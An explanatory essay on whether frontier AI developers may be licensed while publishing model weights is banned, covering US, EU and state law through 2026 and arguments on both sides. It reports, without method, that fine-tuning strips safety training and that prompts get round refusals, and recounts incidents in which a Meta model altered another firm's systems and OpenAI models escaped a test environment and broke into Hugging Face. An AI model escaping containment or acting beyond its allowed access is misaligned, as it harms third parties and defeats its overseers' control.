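# Whether private firms may build frontier AI while open release is prohibited

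## Open and closed models, and how the law treats them now

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training, which takes a great deal of computing power, sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to a user. A company that has trained a model can keep the file on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which is called a closed model, or post the file for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight model.

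Governments have begun to ask whether the law should treat open and closed models differently at the frontier, meaning among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Under a closed-only rule, private firms could build frontier models and sell hosted access to them, but nobody could publish the weights. Supporters worry that a release cannot be undone, while opponents worry that the rule would leave the technology with a handful of companies. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has such a rule. The main federal arrangement in the United States instead applies only to closed models, giving agencies early access to them.

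### What a person with the weights can do

The customer of a closed model sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The developer can therefore log, screen or refuse any request, close the customer's account, change the model overnight or retire it. A person who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without going through the developer. The largest models need a server with several costly chips, but anyone can rent such a server by the hour.

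Anyone who holds the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning is further training that alters how an existing model behaves; a retailer might use it to teach a model its product catalogue. It can also undo some of a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that developers add to stop it from helping with serious harm. The developer's own filters and monitoring are lost immediately because they ran on the developer's servers. Removing the refusals trained into the weights takes some work, though apparently not much. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, describe the cost and effort as minimal, and MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says it takes only minutes for some models. *Beyond the Binary* also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally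 weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, and MacCarthy points out that fine-tuning can remove safety features there too. But these developers, unlike those of open models, hold the altered copies and can switch them off.

Open release is also permanent. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". Suppose a developer learns a month after launch that its model is unusually good at helping people break into hospital networks. If the model is closed, the developer can start blocking those requests the same afternoon. If the weights are public, it can post a corrected version, but people who want to use the model for break-ins have no reason to switch.

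These properties are also why people want open models. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company. A researcher can examine the internals and repeat an experiment five years later on exactly the same model. A business that builds on published weights does not have to worry that the supplier will raise the price or withdraw the product. The risks and benefits come mostly from the same properties, which is part of why compromise is hard.

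Developers often publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Özcan and colleagues think these terms are hard to enforce. They cite Meta, whose models were allegedly used in Chinese military work even though its licence prohibited military use. This is only one allegation, but the difficulty looks general, because a licensor must discover a breach before it can act and receives no reports of how a model is used on a private machine.

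### Degrees of openness

Few releases are fully open. Developers use code and training data to produce a model's weights, and Özcan and colleagues observe that they often describe a model as open when they have shared only the weights. In software, "open source" has long meant that the code is public and anyone may modify and redistribute it. The Open Source Initiative has published a definition for AI that is meant to hold to the same standard. Many well-known "open" models do not meet it. Outsiders can run and alter them, but cannot rebuild them from scratch or check what went into them.

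Closed models also vary in who can use them. A lab may keep a model for its own staff, share it with a few vetted partners, or sell access to the public. Some people propose staged release, in which the developer moves through these options as evidence of safety accumulates and publishes the weights last. Özcan and colleagues favour a similar approach.

For a lawmaker, the most important step is when the weights leave the developer's control, because until then the developer can still reverse course. Making the training data public matters a good deal to science but has little effect on whether a stranger can remove the safeguards.

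A closed-only rule would also need to distinguish frontier models from all others. In mid-2025 Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times larger than others in that group. Size is now a rough proxy for capability, but models that differ this much in size are still very different products. Drafters therefore usually set a coverage threshold, an amount of training compute, revenue or tested capability below which a rule does not apply. A student who publishes a small translation model would fall well under any threshold now in use.

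### Two firms and four rules

In a simple example, two firms train equally capable frontier models. Firm A keeps its weights and sells hosted access, while Firm B publishes its weights. A legislature has four broad choices for how to treat them.

| Rule | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Open release stays lawful | May sell access | May publish |
| Closed-only rule | May sell access, perhaps under a licence | May not publish |
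| One safety test for all | May sell access if its model passes | May publish if its model passes |
| Halt to private frontier development | May not build the model | May not build the model |

The two models in the example are equal so that publication is the only issue. Real open models have usually trailed the best closed ones by some months, which affects how much danger a given release adds.

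Under the third rule, an examiner could test Firm B's model as the firm ships it, with refusals in place, or as a determined user would have it a day later, with the refusals trained out. The two firms might get the same result if the examiner tests the shipped version, but Firm B might fail where Firm A passes if the examiner tests the modified one. In that case, applying the same test to both firms would in practice prohibit the open release of many frontier models while allowing equivalent closed models. How much the third rule differs from the second therefore depends heavily on which version examiners test.

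The second and fourth rules both assume that frontier models are dangerous, but they differ on whether companies may build them. Someone who favours a halt thinks Firm A's model is also too dangerous to exist, either because thieves might copy the weights or because the model might do harm while running on Firm A's own servers. A supporter of the closed-only rule has to believe that keeping the model on those servers reduces the danger enough to allow it.

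### The United States: early access to closed models only

For a while in 2026, the federal government appeared to be considering stricter oversight than it eventually adopted. Before a draft order appeared in May, some administration officials publicly compared the oversight they were considering to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before they can be sold, according to Tech Policy Press in *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The May draft already ruled out mandatory approval. It would have asked developers to submit models voluntarily up to 90 days before public release, but after industry representatives objected that this would slow products down, the signed version cut the period to 30 days, as EDUCAUSE reports in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

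President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, agencies were to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The order includes these partners so that defenders of critical infrastructure get the model early. The designation depends on cyber capability, and the order sets up no equivalent benchmark for biological or chemical weapons, which figure heavily in arguments about open weights.

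Section 3(c) bears most directly on a closed-only rule. Under that clause, no agency may read the section as authority to require a licence or other advance approval before developers build, publish or distribute a new AI model. An agency that wanted to stop Firm B from publishing could not rely on this order, though it might rely on something else. The clause limits only its own section and does not bind Congress, where bills that would make some testing mandatory are pending. Nor did it stop the government in June from requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, an episode that the Congressional Research Service mentions in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Congressional Research Service also listed ways a voluntary scheme could fall short: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow,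 or a month might be too short to find the risks.

The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones, but the framework does. White House staff took companies through the framework on 4 August. The White House did not publish the text, so what outsiders know comes from people at or close to those meetings. According to the sources who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers a model only if it is closed, performs at the state of the art and poses a risk to national security. A further clause rules out any reading of the framework that would restrict open models after their release. During the 30 days, the government would keep the submitted model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it, and officials from several offices would share the review.

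Nobody has clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", a source told Fortune for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, which leaves little time to fix any problems the reviewers find. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that people familiar with the framework expected it to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many companies with less advanced systems would probably have nothing to submit.

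For the two firms, this is nearly the reverse of a closed-only rule. The government asks Firm A to hand over its model a month early, while Firm B can publish an equally capable model without contacting the government. The burden on Firm A is light, and it may in principle refuse. But MacCarthy considers the scheme voluntary in name only, because a company that does not cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) put this more mildly, saying that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces".

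MacCarthy, who thinks excluding open models from the framework was a mistake, attributes it partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged copying of American ones. The campaigners defended open models in general, and in MacCarthy's view they won more than they needed. Accounts differ on how much the exclusion covers. Axios' sources described it as covering all open models, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for open-weight models made by US companies. The difference has little practical effect on Chinese models, since the framework is voluntary and Chinese labs have little to gain from the American goodwill that taking part might earn.

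The exemption has not satisfied all open developers. Smaller and open-source labs told Fortune that they feared buyers would prefer closed models with something like a government seal of approval. In September a group of 28 organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. Both concerns suggest that exemption from review is not necessarily favourable treatment, though the market effects they describe had not had time to appear.

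The exclusion may not last, or may already have ended. On 13 August PYMNTS reported, in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in the testing. Xinhua's sources had already suggested that an exempt model could face review later if its capabilities jumped. The framework was still secret in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so it is hard for outsiders to know which models are now exempt. Even including open models would move the United States towards the third rule, a common test, and that test would be voluntary.

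### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check whether those controls work, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

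It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on some. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have the board committee meet, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

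These commitments apply to companies regardless of what they do with their weights, and not all the signatories are Firm As. Meta sells access to a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, and in August it planned to publish the weights of the next version, according to MacCarthy. Meta can apply all four layers while it trains a model and decides whether to release it. Once the weights are published, Meta can do little to keep its promise to monitor the model "during deployment", because the model is running on other people's machines. The accord has no separate provision for that case, and nothing in its four layers would stop the release.

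### State laws

Three states have gone further than the federal government by making their rules binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

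All three laws concern disclosure and process. If Firm A and Firm B are both large enough, they would have to write down how they manage catastrophic risk and report when something goes wrong. Firm B may publish its weights once it has met these requirements.

### The European Union: an exemption that ends near the frontier

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, starts with lighter duties for developers of open models than for developers of closed ones. Under Article 53, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the model. Developers of open models are exempt from both duties if the licence is free and open-source, so that anyone may use, change and redistribute the model, and if the weights are public along with information about the model's architecture and use. A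 restrictive licence like those Meta has used would probably not meet the licence condition, so a model's degree of openness affects its developer's legal duties. Even an exempt developer must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 51 presumes such risk when training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and attack. Frontier models are well above the compute threshold, so European law treats a small Firm B more lightly than a small Firm A but gives both the same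 duties at the frontier.

That puts the EU nearest to the third rule, except that no examiner has to approve the model first. The developer evaluates the model itself, with help from a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues note that the code recommends core safety measures for open and closed models alike. The code also acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, so it encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models, reportedly signed the code.

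Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce this by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself, and fining a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. This is the closest that current American or European law comes to a power to prohibit publishing a frontier model for safety reasons. It applies to one model at a time, requires evidence of risk, and carries no presumption against open release. Firm A can comply with a recall by switching off a server, but if Firm B takes down its download page, every copy already downloaded will still work.

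## The case for licensing firms and prohibiting publication of weights

The case for a closed-only rule starts from the fact that a developer can take back a hosted model but not a published one. A supporter can set it out as five premises:

1. Some frontier models can help people cause mass harm, or soon will.
2. A developer that hosts its model can watch how people use it, correct it and withdraw it.
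3. Nobody can do these things once the weights are public.
4. A government can inspect a few developers but not millions of downloaders.
5. Hosted access delivers most of the benefit that society wants from frontier AI.

A legislature that accepts all five claims has reason to let Firm A sell access under a licence and to forbid Firm B from publishing its weights. The first four are claims of fact, which evidence could in principle settle, but the fifth is partly a judgement about what matters.

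### Where opponents can resist

The case depends most on the danger premise. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is about models that could let a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, or that could make catastrophic cyberattacks possible. It cites an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. The search produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. But making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules, and the system was specialised, not general-purpose. Like *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), the paper is concerned with future models. Anderljung and colleagues did not think that the models of 2023 posed severe risks yet, and Seger and colleagues did not claim that any existing model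 was too risky to publish.

Some opponents doubt that the models are dangerous. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest essay in AI Frontiers, cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found it unclear how much AI helps bad actors develop or spread pandemic pathogens. Others accept that a model is dangerous but deny that publishing it adds much risk, because an attacker could get the same help from a textbook or last year's open model. If they are right, the rest of the argument for prohibiting publication is weak.

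The two sides partly agree about hosted models. The AI Frontiers essay concedes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by keeping their weights private, can monitor for malicious use, prevent harmful fine-tuning and cut off users, and that these measures lower risk. The dispute is about how much control remains in practice. Users have repeatedly found prompts that get round a model's refusals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, also warns in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that capable autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people use them. Screening customers would not prevent that. MacCarthy describes a mild case from 2026, in which Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing vendor's mistake and altered another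 company's internal systems.

A supporter can answer that hosting only has to reduce the danger, and that Meta could at least fix or withdraw its model afterwards. That seems right for moderate dangers. But if a single failure could be catastrophic, switching the model off the next day would help little, and the argument starts to support a halt to private development.

Control also depends on the weights staying with the developer. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model. Anderljung and colleagues note that users had posted them on several websites within a week. A closed-only rule that let firms give weights to vetted outsiders would therefore still leave them vulnerable to leaks.

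Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, and hardly anyone disputes this. Opponents of prohibition question whether publication makes the world less safe on balance, since it also helps defenders. Publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because strangers find the bugs, the maintainer issues a patch, and most users install it. Seger and colleagues give several reasons to expect highly capable AI models to be different. Attackers can remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model to add new abilities, and learn about weaknesses they could not easily have found otherwise. Studying a model's flaws takes a long time, the fixes are often difficult, and nobody can make users adopt them.

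The open letter that Microsoft (2026) published draws the opposite lesson from software. Its signatories argue that a broad community with access to the weights will find vulnerabilities and build safeguards, and that dependence on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. Developers may also be able to reduce the risk of open release by leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model. Users easily disabled the safety filter on the first version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, so its developer removed inappropriate images from the training data for later versions. People who remove a model's refusals can do less harm if it never learned dangerous knowledge, unless they can train that knowledge back in.

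The claim about inspection rests on the high cost of training. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one cost far less, so many more people could afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one. The builders are few, large and easy to find. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that American law has regulated corporations for centuries, often successfully, and proposes aiming frontier AI law at large developers instead of at particular models or uses. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) that governments which let dangerous models spread would later have to police every device capable of running them, or at least of fine-tuning them, so on this view the closed-only rule is less intrusive.

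But Firm B is also a large developer, and an inspector can examine its model before release as thoroughly as Firm A's. The inspector loses only the ability to monitor what others do with the weights after release. The number of developers may also grow. In a separate 2024 submission to the US government, MIRI expected that better chips and more efficient algorithms would let more and more actors train models as capable as the closed models of that time, and that some of those actors would share the weights. If that happens, the rule will do little more than delay the spread of such models. The value of the delay depends on how people use it. Seger and colleagues think that some models may become safe to publish later, as society builds up its defences.

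The case for prohibiting publication depends partly on how one values the benefits of open release. Seger and colleagues think that other kinds of access can deliver much of what people want from it. Researchers and auditors can have deeper access than ordinary customers, and the public can benefit from a system that it does not operate. If a drug-discovery model could also find new toxins, a designated user could run it in a controlled setting, and everyone who needed the resulting medicines could still have them. Seger and colleagues also doubt that publication spreads power as widely as its supporters hope. In their view, it gives the general public little say over AI, and a company that publishes a powerful model has made a large decision on everyone else's behalf.

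The AI Frontiers essay calls the alternative "digital feudalism", an economy in which small businesses and public agencies have to rent an indispensable tool from a handful of companies and take their privacy promises on trust. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, the open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A closed-only rule would stop people from independently modifying the best models. Safety tests can't show how to weigh that freedom against a small chance of disaster.

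### From some models to all frontier models

The argument's premises are about some models, but its conclusion applies to every frontier model. The premises most directly support a narrower ban on publishing models above a danger threshold. To justify a ban on publishing any frontier model, a supporter has to add that nobody can reliably tell the dangerous models from the safe ones before release.

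There is decent evidence that tests before release can miss some of a model's abilities. Anderljung and colleagues describe abilities that appeared unexpectedly as models grew, and others that users discovered only after release. For instance, people found that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Years after GPT-3 launched, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Fine-tuning and new tools can also add abilities after testing. A government may therefore learn only after the weights are out that it should have kept a model closed.

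Suppose the best available tests miss a serious danger in one frontier model out of fifty (an invented figure). If Firm A made the dangerous model, the public is exposed until somebody notices and Firm A blocks the dangerous use. If Firm B made it and published the weights, the exposure lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. The tests are equally good in both cases, but the same mistake does far more harm in the second. A supporter of the category ban concludes that no current test is good enough to justify an irreversible release.

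This is the best argument for the pure rule, but it supports a delay better than a permanent ban. Firm B could host its model for a year before publishing the weights, and in that time let outside testers fine-tune it for dangerous purposes and study what ordinary users discover. This would reduce the chance of missing a danger, though not to zero. Mowshowitz acknowledges that if a clearly stronger model is already public and has done little damage, that is also some evidence about the weaker one. A rule that forbids publication regardless of the evidence needs a further reason, perhaps that officials would face too much pressure to approve releases, or that even a tiny chance of the worst outcomes is too high.

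### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers, consultants and senators made proposals on AI. None became law, and most were narrower than a ban on open-source AI, though they can look like one in hindsight.

"Frontier AI Regulation", published in July 2023 by Anderljung and colleagues, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, discusses a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and perhaps another to develop one. Governments already require similar permission to sell a new drug or test an experimental aircraft. Anderljung and colleagues thought only the highest-risk activities would warrant a licence, and warned that regulation can strengthen companies already in the market. They were cautious about open release, writing that it "may be prudent" to hold back potentially dangerous capabilities until developers can show that deployment is safe, just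 as security researchers often keep a software flaw quiet until the affected company has a patch. A footnote quotes a blunter advocate, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted rules under which models above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The framework does not mention open weights, so Firm B could have met all of these conditions and then published its weights. The provision closest to a publication ban is a call for export controls on advanced models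 going to China, Russia and other adversaries. People in those countries can download whatever is posted publicly, so strict controls might have ended open release, but the senators did not draw that conclusion. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed both the licences and the controls on proliferation.

Seger and colleagues came closer to the closed-only rule that autumn. They expected some future models to be "too risky to open-source", at least at first, and wanted governments to use liability, fines or licensing to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough. But they wanted a risk assessment for each model, and they denied wanting development to happen "behind closed doors".

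The proposal closest to the full rule came from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that wrote a report for the US State Department. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) proposed a new federal agency with the power to license AI development and deployment, backed by civil and criminal liability. The full report went further than its public summary. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, it recommended that authorities "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison for violators.

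Gladstone's proposal would have restricted Firm A as well. As Mowshowitz describes it, the proposal sorted models into tiers by training compute. Developers could freely publish models in the bottom tier. In the middle tiers they would need permission and would have to protect their weights, which rules out publishing them. Nobody could train a model in the top tier. According to Mowshowitz, that tier began at 10^25 operations, low enough to include GPT-4, but a co-author of the report replied that the numbers were illustrations, not recommendations.

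Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the team had spent a long time looking for ways around the recommendation. They were swayed by how cheaply users could remove a model's guardrails. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wondered whether open developers would just move to Europe. The report also acknowledges that better algorithms might one day make it impractical to control AI through computing power, and suggests that the new agency could explore blocking research papers on efficient training. A government might therefore have to restrict research as well as weights to keep a ban effective. The report's first page says that its views are not those of the State Department, so the ban is not a US government proposal.

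In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy offered Congress a model bill with separate permits for hardware, training, holding weights and deployment. The bill required officials to weigh the risks and benefits of open models, without deciding automatically for or against them. Mowshowitz wrote in *RTFB* (2024) that he found this hard to take seriously. An applicant for a deployment permit would submit plans for tracing use of the model, limiting risky modifications and shutting the system down if necessary. Nobody can do these things once the weights are published. He concluded that officials who applied the criteria honestly would have to refuse every open model in the high-concern tier, and that the law should simply prohibit them. If he is right, a sufficiently demanding test would in effect ban publication.

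Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed the clearest version of a danger threshold in their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It covered future models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A developer would notify an oversight body before training, secure the model against theft, and obtain a licence before release. Examiners would consider only safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. A low-risk model could get a licence "for open-source deployment", while a riskier one might be restricted to vetted customers or limited public use. Romney called the framework a starting point for discussion in the announcement from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme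 AI Risks*.

The AI Frontiers essay quotes the line about low-risk models and adds that such proposals would make it a crime to upload or even download open models. The four senators' text mentions no criminal penalties. The essay's description fits a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from the senator's office, lists bans on importing AI technology from China, exporting it there, doing joint research with Chinese companies and investing in Chinese AI. TechInformed (2025) reported that the bill would prohibit Americans from downloading DeepSeek R1, with up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. In the bill's text (U.S. Congress, 2025), the criminal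 provision applies to wilful violations.

Hawley's bill belongs more to the history of trade policy than to that of the closed-only rule. It has no danger threshold, and its import ban depends on where a model comes from. It would ban a harmless Chinese model but allow a dangerous American one to be published, unless a court treated posting it online as an export to China. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argues that the bill could damage the technical lead it was meant to protect.

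Federal policy instead allowed developers to publish weights. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, reported in 2024 that it had too little evidence either to justify restricting weights or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. It added that a ban at that point would have limited the gathering of evidence. The administration's 2025 *AI Action Plan* left the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer".

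### The nuclear comparison

Supporters of strict AI rules often cite nuclear power, an industry in which private companies run dangerous plants under licence while the law keeps bomb designs secret. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 initially kept nuclear science secret and under government control. It also forbade private companies to own or use nuclear fuel, as Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* recounts. Congress replaced it in 1954 with an Act meant to bring in private enterprise.

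Under the 1954 Act, a company that wanted to generate nuclear power needed a permit to build the reactor and a licence to run it, which the Atomic Energy Commission could modify or revoke. The company could own the reactor, but the government owned the fuel and leased it out until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. Separate offences in the Act's chapter on enforcement (U.S. Congress, 1954) dealt with communicating, receiving and disclosing "Restricted Data". This category covered information about the design of weapons and the production and use of nuclear material, unless the Commission had declassified it. By 1955 the Commission had declassified most of its literature on reactors. The *Atomic Energy Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) still combines commercial licences with a prohibition on the military side.

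For seventy years, American law has licensed a private nuclear industry while restricting closely related information. But the Atomic Energy Commission could separate civilian knowledge, such as how a reactor works, from weapons knowledge, such as how to build a bomb. In 1955 it released the civilian knowledge and kept the weapons knowledge secret, which looks more like a danger threshold than a category ban. A frontier model cannot be divided as neatly, because the same file that helps a student with chemistry homework might, if the danger premise holds, help a terrorist. Restricting that file means restricting a product that people use for many purposes.

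Copying is another difficulty. Nuclear fuel is scarce and heavy, inspectors can count it, and stealing it reduces the stock. Anyone who has a file of weights can copy it for almost nothing. Weights are therefore more like Restricted Data than like uranium, yet a person who stole a bomb design would still need the uranium. Someone who wants to use a model to attack computer networks needs only the weights and some rented chips, although a would-be bioterrorist would still need a laboratory and materials. A supporter can say that this makes protecting weights more important than protecting bomb designs ever was, but it also makes the weights harder to protect.

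The nuclear secrets of 1954 came from a government project that was classified from the beginning, whereas private companies produce model weights, and some of the strongest open ones come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. A US licence does not bind a Chinese laboratory that publishes at home. Nuclear secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949, and later controls relied on treaties and international inspectors, which do not yet exist for weights. Restricting information also raises a constitutional problem that licensing a reactor does not, as the US government found in 1979 when it sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

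### Who holds the view now

In its pure form, the rule would stop Firm B from publishing a frontier model even if the model had passed every available test. That version has few visible defenders in 2026. Andrés Lanzos comes close, having written on his personal site in February that open-source and open-weight language models "should be banned and heavily regulated". His *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated* compares them to nuclear technology and chemical weapons, and proposes "licensed access, controlled distribution, mandatory evaluation, and accountability". He does not explain how a ban and licensed access would fit together, though a closed-only rule is one way to combine them.

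Lanzos also lists prominent people who have warned about open release. By his account, the computer scientist Wendy Hall called it "really very scary" to open-source human-level AI before regulating it, Yoshua Bengio has argued for restricting access to the most dangerous systems, and Geoffrey Hinton wants serious regulation. A person could hold all three opinions without supporting a prohibition, and could still want Firm B to be free to publish once its model had passed a test.

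The large closed developers keep their best weights private, but that does not necessarily mean they want the law to make others do the same. According to the AI Frontiers essay, OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licences and export controls, but neither measure in itself bans publication. OpenAI released an open model, GPT-OSS, in August 2025, two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. Anthropic's position is closer to supporting the same safety test for all models.

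The better-known proposals of 2026 would restrict models according to how dangerous they are. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which the safer a model is shown to be, the more openly its developer may release it. MacCarthy calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea", but he would outlaw any model, open or closed, that failed its safety assessment, and he would make compliance a condition of selling in the American market. He is not persuaded by the objection that users can strip the safeguards from an open model after it passes, because people can remove them from closed models too. He does not say whether examiners should test Firm B's model with its refusals removed. Testing it that way would bring his rule close to the ban he rejects.

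## The case for one safety test for open and closed models

Supporters of a common test want the law to limit how dangerous a frontier model may be, whether or not its developer publishes the weights. They object to a ban on publication because it stops harmless open models and doesn't restrict dangerous closed ones.

OpenAI disclosed an example of the latter in July 2026. Models it was running against an internal hacking benchmark had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, the repository for open models. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the benchmark and took about ten days to identify the problem, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). Nobody had published the models' weights, so a ban on open release would not have prevented the breach. A required test before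 release might not have prevented it either, since the breach happened while OpenAI was testing the models.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

The same month, the Trump administration considered acting against models like Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Dozens of companies signed the open letter that Microsoft published in defence of open weights. Anthropic did not, and critics accused it of using safety to protect its closed-model business, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

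In a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July, Amodei answered that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. Publishing model weights hardly affects that risk, because the most dangerous model may be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. Amodei would respond with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and action against large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

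He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He grants that open models may be riskier than closed ones on these risks, since developers give up control of them. But he thinks banning American businesses from using open models would be useless, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

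That is a good argument against the ban officials were considering, which concerned the use of Chinese models, but it does not work against a closed-only rule. If the law stopped Firm B from publishing its weights, attackers would lose access to them along with everyone else. Against such a rule, Amodei has to rely on his other claim, that whether open models carry extra risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and he welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

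He fears the tests will show that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defence would take years to organise. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open models safer. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

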